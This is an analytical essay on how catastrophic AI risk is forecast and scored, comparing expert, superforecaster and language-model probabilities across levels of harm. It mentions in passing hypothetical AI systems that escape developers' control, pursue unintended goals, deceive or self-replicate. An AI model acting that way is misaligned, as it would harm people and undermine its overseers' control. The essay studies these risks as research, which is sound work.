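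The ranked probability score extends the Brier score to ordered categories. In its simplest form, it adds up the Brier scores at every threshold between categories, so near misses get lower, and therefore better, scores than distant ones. Suppose an event kills 5,000 people, one forecaster was certain of fewer than 50 deaths, and another was certain of extinction. Adding up squared errors category by category would give both forecasters a score of 2. The ranked probability score gives the first forecaster 1 and the second 3.

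Suppose a second forecaster, Ben, agrees with Mara that extinction has a 0.5% chance, but gives the other three rungs 5%, 2% and 1%, where Mara gives them 40%, 7% and 1.5%. The table shows how both would score under three outcomes.

| Deaths in the worst event | Brier score on extinction, both | Ranked score, Mara | Ranked score, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000025 | 0.165 | 0.003 |
| 5,000 | 0.000025 | 0.365 | 0.903 |
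| 300,000 | 0.000025 | 1.225 | 1.863 |

For the outcome of 300,000 deaths, Mara's score is (0.40 − 1)² + (0.07 − 1)² + 0.015² + 0.005². The ranked score distinguishes the two forecasters whatever happens, which a yes-or-no question about extinction cannot do. One decade would still be weak evidence of who forecasts better. Ben scores better if nothing happens, but Mara also thought that was more likely than not.

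The ranked score also barely separates small probabilities at the top of the ladder. Suppose a plague kills a fifth of humanity. Mara gave the loss of a tenth or more a 1.5% chance, and a third forecaster gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores at that rung are almost equal, at 0.970 and 0.9998, although Mara's probability was 150 times the other. The logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) when the event happens, gives them 4.2 and 9.2. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues recommend it for extreme risks for this reason in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of zero gets an infinitely bad score if the event occurs.

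Scoring rules that compare forecasts with the outcome don't work for a question that resolves in 2100, or for one whose outcome would leave nobody to do the scoring. Reciprocal scoring uses other people's forecasts in place of the outcome. Organisers divide forecasters with good records into two separate groups and ask each forecaster to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes.

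Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers does not obviously reward the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must say how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century and who win only if their answers match. All three could say zero without researching the question, and none would gain by being the only one to change their answer. But if everyone knows that one of them always researches the question carefully, and expects careful research to lead to a single answer, the others do best to research it too.

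In a randomised test on questions with known outcomes, forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those under an ordinary proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. In a second study, highly accurate forecasters used reciprocal scoring to rank 13 policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths.

The method gives Mara a reason to leave out anything she expects the other group not to know. Large groups reduce this problem, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if Mara expects the others to share a bias, she will score better by copying it, however large the groups are. This is the more serious problem for questions about extinction, where there is little evidence to find. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022)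 still propose the method for such questions in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, though they acknowledge that the gains might extend only one to five years ahead.

### How the choice of categories changes the answer

People tend to spread probability too evenly over whatever categories they see. The probability they give an event therefore depends on how the question divides up the possible outcomes, which psychologists call partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found this in five studies. They suggest that people start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know.

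In *Experimental Business Research*, Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) describe an experiment in which members of a society of decision analysts estimated how many members the society would have in five years. Half saw four ranges up to 1,000 members and one above that, while the other half saw one range up to 1,000 and four above it. In another experiment, business students estimated where two stock indices would end the year.

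| Event | Median when it was one category | Median when it was split |
|---|---|---|
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 12% | 27%, over four categories |
| Jakarta index closes at 4,000 or below | 25% | 75%, over three categories |
| NASDAQ index closes at 4,000 or below | 25% | 50%, over three categories |

Both stock questions had four categories. The students knew almost nothing about Jakarta, and their median answers there were exactly what they would get by splitting the probability equally among the categories. Knowing more about the NASDAQ reduced the effect, but a twofold difference remained. The decision analysts, who elicit probabilities for a living or study how to do it, were also susceptible.

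Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem, because "yes" and "no" are two categories. When University of Chicago students judged the chance that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the week, the median was 30%. When they judged the chance that the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday, the median was 15%, close to one in seven. The second wording probably made them think of seven days rather than two possible answers.

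This bias matters most for the smallest probabilities. Suppose Mara's answers give 90% weight to her own beliefs and 10% to an equal split across the categories. With five categories, an equal split puts 20% on each, so she would report 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.45% for extinction, almost five times the 0.5% she believes. Her 60% for fewer than 50 deaths would fall only to 56%.

Organisers can estimate the pull by giving different people different categories. Three of Mara's five categories are above 100,000 deaths, and she would report a total of 12.3% for them. If only one of the five were above 100,000 deaths, she would report 8.3%. Splitting the probability equally among the categories would put 60% above 100,000 deaths in the first version and 20% in the second. Her answers differ by 4 points where the equal shares differ by 40, so the pull is a tenth, and removing it from either answer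 recovers her true 7%. Real answers are noisier, so this method needs many respondents. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) built a correction of this kind for online surveys in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*. It also allows for people's earlier answers influencing later ones. Asking for a range of probabilities instead of a single number does not remove the bias. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found it in people's upper and lower limits too.

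### Incoherent answers, tiny probabilities and misleading medians

Answers on a ladder can contradict each other if someone gives a larger disaster a higher probability than a smaller one. Answers for different time periods can also conflict. A constant yearly risk f adds up to 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ over T years, so a 1% yearly risk becomes 9.6% over a decade and 63% over a century. If Mara says 7% for the decade and 1% a year, at least one answer is wrong, unless she expects the risk to change. Tetlock and colleagues found that people's forecasts for 10 and 25 years were generally too low relative to their five-year forecasts.

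Organisers can fix contradictory answers by showing all the thresholds on one page, along with what the answers imply, such as the probability left for each band, so that forecasters can correct them. They should also keep the original answers, because a contradiction may mean the forecaster had not thought about the question. In the long-range study, the group whose forecasts followed the formula most closely was also the more accurate on its subject.

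People make larger errors when they estimate tiny probabilities. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) describes an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director. Members of the public first put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 2%. After the researchers showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events, the median fell to one in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop. In follow-up work, the researchers removed the lowest example and found that several people were simply picking the lowest number shown.

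So neither figure is a good measure of what the public believes. A survey should at least let people write "1 in 50,000", but researchers also need evidence that people can use such numbers. They could test formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths by lightning, and adopt the format that produces the most accurate answers. Karger said in 2024 that Pavel Atanasov was leading an experiment of this kind, and that some formats were doing better than others, though it had only a few hundred people's forecasts so far.

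A median can also hide a split among forecasters. If six forecasters say 0.1% and four say 20%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 8%. If two of the six switch to 20%, the median jumps to 20%. The medians at different thresholds may also come from different people, in which case the published curve matches nobody's beliefs. Surveys should publish the full spread of answers, or at least the quartiles and the mean. Karger advises people who use such forecasts to try both the high and the low numbers. If the decision is the same either way, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision, and if it changes, they should be less confident in it.

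### The objection that the numbers are too unreliable

Better questions cannot help if forecasters have nothing to base their answers on. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have no such basis for estimating the probability of extinction from AI. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on numbers that nobody can justify, but not to private forecasting.

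Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. The first is a reference class, a set of similar past events, such as an insurer's records of car accidents. Extinction from AI has none, and they dismiss substitutes such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution. The second is a theory, such as the physics that lets astronomers extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to larger ones that nobody has seen. No comparable theory covers AI. The third is the forecaster's track record, which Narayanan and Kapoor say is useless for rare events.

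They support that claim with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never reports less than 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred is affected, and the difference in score on those events is tiny. They calculate that telling the two forecasters apart with confidence would take about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

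The result depends heavily on mixing rare events with common ones. If organisers asked only about rare events, they could catch the second forecaster much sooner. Suppose that forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a few hundred questions can be enough to catch someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million, though telling one in 10,000 from one in a million would take tens of thousands of questions. The reference class problem would remain, because someone who is accurate about lightning deaths may have no special insight into AI.

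Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts of extinction are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study it, and the logarithmic score's infinite penalty for forecasting 0% for an event that then happens encourages forecasters to report the higher end of their range. The second reason is weaker because a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the average. If Mara thought 1% and 0.01% were equally plausible, she should report about 0.5%. That is half the higher figure and about 50 times the lower one, but it is also the right number for calculating expected deaths.

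Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts up to 25 years after people made them, which makes their long-range study a useful test. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than the others on the nuclear questions. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. The specialists' Brier score over 25 years was 0.05. Someone who knew in advance how many countries would go nuclear, but not which ones, would have scored worse, at 0.10.

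Specialists did no better than non-specialists on questions about borders, though both groups beat the same kind of benchmark. The samples were small, and only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, changed their nuclear status. The researchers also chose events that happened in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, and they describe their method as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

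The study therefore shows that some people can forecast decades ahead, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny. They accept that forecasters have earned a track record in geopolitics, and the study's results on very rare events support their position. In 1997, the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because no such attack happened. A single attack before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with logarithmic scores, where lower is better, of 3.21 for the specialists and 2.63 for the others. The ranking reflects what happened to occur in that decade more than which group understood the risk.

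### Whether smaller disasters are easier to forecast

Mid-sized disasters have better reference classes than extinction does. Past epidemics, wars and industrial accidents are poor guides to whether AI will end humanity, but a forecaster considering an AI-enabled epidemic that kills 200,000 people can start from how often epidemics of that size occur. The forecaster then has to estimate how much AI changes that rate. This step has no long record to draw on, but there is some evidence, such as tests of whether AI models help people with laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, because forecasters can build up a track record on them.

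This advantage depends on a catastrophe's cause as well as its size. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and killed 1,000 people, the event would fall in the lower band, but past accidents would be of little help in estimating its likelihood. That estimate would depend on many of the same unknowns as a forecast of extinction.

Track records also quickly become less useful as the death toll rises. Mara gave a 40% chance that an event would kill at least 50 people in the next decade, and Ben gave 5%, so such an event would favour Mara by 8 to 1. A decade without one would favour Ben by about 1.6 to 1. At 100,000 deaths, where they gave 7% and 2%, a decade without such an event would favour Ben by only 1.05 to 1. The evidence would favour him by 20 to 1 only after almost six centuries without one, even if AI stayed the same throughout. They agree on the probability of extinction,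 so no outcome there could favour either of them.

For the lower band, a usable record could exist within a decade or two. For the middle band, forecasters will have to rely on past disasters and on evidence about AI's effects, and for the upper band the objection applies almost as strongly as it does to extinction. Sarma and colleagues similarly find that too few forecasts of when AI will match humans at most economically valuable work have resolved to show which forecasters are well calibrated, and that people with the same information still disagree. They therefore advise governments to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. That is easier to justify for a mid-sized disaster, because many of the preparations are comparatively cheap. A hospital can justify backing up its computer systems with a much rougher estimate than a government would need to halt AI development.

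## What surveys and tournaments predict at each level of harm

Forecasters have published many probabilities for AI killing a tenth of humanity or more, a few for disasters with about 50 deaths, and very few for anything in between. The main studies, which date from 2022 to 2026, differ in their questions and in the kinds of people who answered them, so two estimates can be far apart even when the forecasters roughly agree about AI.

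### Forecasts from 2022 to 2024

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes, they estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and answered dozens of shorter-range questions. They worked alone at first, then in teams, and tried to change each other's minds.

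The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. That leaves roughly 1.75% and 9% for global catastrophes short of extinction. Both groups thought an AI catastrophe would probably leave survivors, since extinction made up about a fifth of the superforecasters' total and a quarter of the experts'.

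Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. Rodriguez and Harris report that the superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, while the experts gave 6%.

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced the tournament's first accuracy results, from questions that had resolved. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a weak reason to prefer the experts' higher estimates of risk, because a superforecaster could have underestimated how fast AI would learn mathematics and still be right that governments would intervene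 before AI killed hundreds of millions of people.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller format with 22 people who disagreed about AI. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the "concerned" participants were all experts on AI or related risks, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. They expected one of the best questions they found to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

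The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low self-reported well-being. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%, a difference of a factor of 1.3, compared with more than 150 before.

The researchers changed both the outcomes and the time horizon, and either change could have closed the gap between the two camps, so we can't conclude that the camps agree about disasters short of extinction. A sceptic who thinks AI will take 300 years to become dangerous would give a low answer for 2100 and a high one for the next thousand years, even if both questions covered the same outcomes. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to ask about the wider set of outcomes by 2100 as well.

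AI Impacts, a research project that surveys machine-learning researchers, used a question with five outcomes. The 738 respondents to its 2022 survey assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among its possible long-run effects on humanity. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives these averages, which add up to 99% because of rounding:

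| Long-run effect | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 24% |
| On balance good | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 18% |
| On balance bad | 17% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 14% |

News reports usually quoted the median for the last category, which was 5%. The average was almost three times as high because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. About 9% of all the researchers surveyed put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more, up from 3% in 2016.

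The survey's closest category to an intermediate catastrophe is "on balance bad", but that could also describe permanent mass unemployment with no deaths. The question has no death tolls or dates, so its answers cannot be plotted on an exceedance curve. The project repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, and the median for the worst category was again about 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the design may have been biased towards alarm.

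Almost nobody had forecast the middle band directly before October 2024. That month, Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters with strong tournament records, published probabilities for several kinds of event that could kill more than a million people. Four forecasters put the probability of a third world war at 10%, 10%, 12% and 40%. The group combined these with a geometric mean, the fourth root of the four numbers multiplied together, and got 15%. An ordinary average would have given 18%, because the 40% answer raises it more.

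One forecaster began with Metaculus forecasts of about 10% each for a war between the United States and China by 2035 and a war between Russia and NATO. The forecaster put the chance that such a war would kill more than 10 million people at perhaps 50%. If the two wars were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 19%, and half of that is close to the 10% that two of the forecasters gave. The forecast covers wars from any cause, so only some of that probability could count as AI-enabled. Although the group had tried to list every cause of catastrophe, it also gave one of its highest probabilities to causes it had not thought of.

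### What LEAP's panel predicted in 2026

LEAP began with 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Its ninth survey, or "wave", ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and included a question about the lower end of the range of harm, which the earlier studies had mostly not covered.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters' estimate was slightly higher than the experts', whereas in the 2022 tournament their estimate of AI catastrophe had been less than a fifth of the experts'. Respondents most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They mentioned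 transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon less often.

Both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it occurs, will come by 2035. The institute also reports a one-in-four chance by 2031 without repeating the "if", but the condition almost certainly still applies. On that reading, the experts' overall probabilities are about 15% by 2031 (a quarter of 62%), 31% by 2035 and 62% by 2050, which implies a fairly steady risk of 3% to 5% a year. If the 2031 figure were unconditional, the experts would be giving 25% by 2031 but still only 31% by 2035. The yearly risk would more than halve in the early 2030s and then almost double, which would be hard to explain.

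Survey respondents also estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Respondents gave separate estimates for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

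| Median expert's probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress raises the forecast risk fivefold by 2050 and 2100 and more than twelvefold by 2030, although the institute describes the effect simply as a fivefold increase. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

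The middle row also gives a rough idea of how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. The figure with no scenario is 24% of the way from the slow estimate to the rapid one for 2030, or (0.3 − 0.08) ÷ (1 − 0.08), and 25% of the way for 2050. The experts therefore answered roughly as if rapid progress had a one-in-four chance and slow progress a three-in-four chance. The estimate is rough because it uses medians and leaves out the survey's third scenario, moderate progress.

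Estimating the chance of rapid progress had caused trouble when LEAP launched in November 2025. LEAP's first survey asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of the world. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

Those are different quantities. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 23% for rapid progress. The pseudonymous blogger titotal explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. It later asked panelists directly when they expected the rapid scenario, and described that survey in *Experts and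 Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

The error does not affect the 2026 catastrophe forecasts, which give the risk if a scenario comes true. It would affect an overall figure that used the 23% to combine those forecasts.

Critics also argued that even the slow scenario was too fast. For example, it included household robots that could do some chores by 2030, while Metaculus forecasters did not expect a general household robot until mid-2032. If the critics are right, LEAP's slow-progress figures are not a minimum, because the survey offered no scenario in which AI progress stalled, and the risk would presumably be lower in that case.

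So far, however, LEAP's experts have not obviously expected too much of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that OpenAI had published a solution to one of these problems, about the equations of fluid flow, that month. This was about 14 years before the forecast's deadline, though the outcome is consistent with a 60% forecast.

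### The Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. "Catastrophic", the highest level, meant more than one million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or harm of comparable severity to something like democracy or privacy. Experts answered once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and again for a scenario in which companies and governments take practical, cost-effective measures.

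| Risk | Catastrophic by 2030, business as usual | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are averages, not medians. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that gain abilities such as deception, weapons design or self-replication, whether the harm comes from criminals, the AI's own goals or an accident. It overlaps with "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers people using AI to attack others. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or countries racing each other and releasing unsafe systems.

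Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of calculation, because the experts never estimated a combined probability and the risks are probably correlated. For example, a single AI-enabled attack could count as several of the risks. But the combined probability cannot be lower than that of the most likely risk, so the experts' average estimates imply that it is at least 21.5%.

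### Forecasts by language models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard that shows the median forecast of a group of AI models. Each week, every model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard launched with four models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

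On 10 September 2026, the models' median probability of a global catastrophe with AI as the proximate cause was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These forecasts imply that the average yearly risk rises from 0.01% in the first twelve months to about 0.14% over the rest of the period to the end of 2030, and to nearly 0.3% between then and 2050.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the models how the risk depends on AI progress. Each model predicted the best score that any AI would have by March 2027 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests. When each model then assumed a high score, which it had given only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, the forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%, a factor of 1.42.

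AIRO also covers the middle band, which has the fewest human forecasts. The models estimate the total harm from several kinds of AI-related incident, including human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The threshold is either 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, summed across incidents, so these probabilities will be higher than the probability of a single event that kills 100,000 people.

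The main evidence for trusting the models comes from ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. GPT-4 had an adjusted Brier score of 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released two years later, scored 0.101 (lower is better). In July 2026 an AI model matched the superforecasters. Taking the median of several models is also sensible. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that 86% of the winners in a fall 2025 tournament for forecasting bots combined several forecasts.

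ForecastBench can only score questions that have resolved, and most of those cover weeks or months. Matching superforecasters on these questions is weak evidence that a model can forecast a catastrophe in 2050, and the superforecasters' own accuracy on them is also weak evidence that they can. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress, so a model could match them and make the same mistake.

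The four models aren't independent either, because they come from two companies and, with web access, can read LEAP's results before answering. Even so, their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). AIRO's forecast of 6% is three times the LEAP experts' 2% for a similar question, while Opus 5's forecast is slightly below the experts'.

### The forecasts side by side

The table below lists the dated forecasts from least to most severe harm. All are for events that AI causes or drives, except the one for a world war.

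| Level of harm | Forecasters | By about 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion | LEAP experts, 2026 | About 15% (by 2031) | 62% | |
| | LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | About 17% (by 2031) | 70% | |
| | LEAP public, 2026 | | 35% | |
| More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion or a comparable harm | Delphi panel, 2025, dangerous capabilities only | 21.5% | | |
| More than 1 million deaths in a world war, any cause | Samotsvety, 2024 | 15% (roughly ten years) | | |
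| A tenth of humanity | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | Tournament experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| | AIRO's models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Existential catastrophe | Sceptics, 2023 | | | 0.12% |
| | Concerned group, 2023 | | | 20% |
| Extinction | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | | | 0.38% |
| | Tournament experts, 2022 | | | 3% |

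Experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while experts in LEAP put it at 5%. The tournament figure comes from AI specialists, whereas LEAP's experts also include economists and policy researchers, so the lower figure does not show that experts became less worried.

For 2050, LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance to the smallest disaster in the table and a 2% chance to a global catastrophe. About 60 percentage points therefore fall between the two, but the answers do not show whether the experts mostly expected events with 60 deaths or 60 million.

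### Why the Delphi panel's numbers are higher than LEAP's

The Delphi panel's 21.5% looks inconsistent with LEAP's 15%. Both questions use a damage threshold of $100 billion, but the Delphi question's death threshold is 20,000 times higher. The Delphi question also has a slightly earlier deadline and covers only one of 24 risks. If the two panels had understood their questions the same way and held similar beliefs, the Delphi figure would have been lower than LEAP's.

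The Delphi study's five answer categories may have inflated some of its lower probabilities for "catastrophic" harm, but they explain the panel's 21.5% less well. People tend to spread probability too evenly across categories, and an equal split would put 20% on each. This bias can raise a low estimate towards 20% but not past it. Saeri and colleagues' 95% confidence interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, so a figure just below 20% is possible, but the experts' other answers show that they did not simply split their points equally. Their average severity was 3.49 on the five-point scale, where an equal split would give 3, and they lowered the probability of catastrophe to 12% when they imagined practical measures. For false or misleading information, the panel's figure was 12.8%. If half of that answer came from an equal split, the experts' real estimate would be 5.6%.

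The use of averages probably explains more of the difference. The Delphi study reports the average answer, which a few very high answers can raise, while LEAP reports the median. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the average for the worst category was 14% and the median was 5%. If the Delphi answers were equally lopsided, the panel's median would be about 8%, or half of LEAP's figure. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, although three rounds of feedback may have brought some of the extreme answers closer together.

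The two studies also count financial losses differently. LEAP asked about one event, while the Delphi question asked how much harm a risk would cause over five years. Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. A harm that costs a steady $10 billion a year totals $50 billion over five years. If it averages $20 billion a year, it reaches the catastrophic threshold, though it may never involve a single event that anyone would call a catastrophe.

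PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panelist who made a similar complaint about job losses. If AI puts 200 graphic designers who each earn $50,000 a year out of work for a year, the damage is well over $1 million, even if everyone else benefits. By the same reasoning, two million such workers would lose $100 billion, which is catastrophic on the Delphi scale. Adding up small losses matters most for risks such as inequality and unemployment, but losses from cyberattacks can also accumulate. LEAP's experts expected cumulative cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to pass $100 billion before 2030 even with slow AI progress, though AI would cause only some of those losses.

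Intangible harms could also raise the Delphi figures. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* shows that a "total surveillance state" and a "global breakdown of truth and trust" counted as catastrophic. LEAP's question excluded both unless they also caused deaths or damage. Power centralisation is much more likely to produce a surveillance state by 2030 than to kill a million people, so its 18% probably consists largely of intangible harms. Dangerous capabilities include persuasion and political strategy, so intangible harms may also account for some of its 21.5%. Each figure combines tangible and intangible harms, so the intangible share can't be calculated.

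The 21.5% estimate also applies only if nobody takes new measures against AI risks, a condition LEAP did not set. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030, so their forecasts presumably allowed for some government action. An expert who thought the two Delphi scenarios equally likely would average 21.5% and 12% to get about 17%. That is close to LEAP's 15%, but it covers only one risk out of 24.

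The choice of experts probably affected the results too. Saeri and colleagues recruited people who work on harms from AI, allowed some to nominate themselves, and asked them only about their own specialities. They acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 20% completed the survey, and concern about AI may have made some more likely to reply. The whole panel also chose its top three concerns from all 24 risks, and weapons and cyberattacks came first. Specialists' worries about their own fields therefore cannot fully explain that risk's high ranking, though they may have raised its estimated probability.

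Another forecast suggests that LEAP's figure may be the unusual one. Metaculus asked whether an AI malfunction would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032, and the forecast stood at 40% in October 2025. That is more than twice LEAP's probability, even though both thresholds are higher and the deadline is about the same. Unlike the Delphi study, the Metaculus question has only two answers, includes no intangible harms and asks about a single event, so the Delphi study's design on these points cannot explain why other forecasts are higher than LEAP's.

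LEAP's use of the word "driven" may explain part of the difference. As the Minab strike showed, someone who applies a strict test of causation can exclude disasters in which AI played a large part. Metaculus forecasters also choose which questions to answer, and those who expect AI disasters may be more likely to answer this one.

The two headline estimates are therefore compatible if LEAP's panel interpreted its question narrowly and the Delphi panel interpreted its own broadly. Researchers could test this by randomly giving members of one panel either LEAP's wording or the Delphi wording, and reporting both medians and averages. Until then, LEAP's 15% is the better estimate of the chance of a single deadly or very expensive event by 2031, because its question is narrower and its median is less sensitive to extreme answers. The Delphi results are more useful for comparing risks, since the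 same scale and biases apply to all 24.

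## How probability falls as the death toll rises

LEAP's forecasts for 2050 put the chance of an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage at 62%, and the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity at 2%. To estimate the probability of at least 100,000 or a million deaths, an analyst has to assume how fast the probability falls as the death toll rises between those two points. The history of wars, famines and epidemics offers some guidance.

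### Power laws

Researchers who study disasters often assume a power law, in which events that are ten times as deadly are always rarer by the same factor:

expected number of events with at least x deaths = k × x⁻ᵃ

The constant k depends on how common such events are overall, and a is the tail exponent. If the exponent is 1, events that are ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. If it is 0.5, they are only about three times as rare, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

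Death tolls in wars vary far more than most everyday quantities, such as height. According to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), the median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates a similar pattern by imagining a United States where heights follow a power law but still average 1.7 metres. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring them in random order would see long runs of tiny people, then a giant who changed the average.

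Whether the exponent is above or below 1 determines whether smaller or larger disasters cause more of the total harm. With an exponent of 0.5, wars that are ten times as deadly are about a third as common, so together they kill about three times as many people, and the largest wars account for most of the expected deaths. With an exponent of 1, each tenfold range of death tolls contributes equally.

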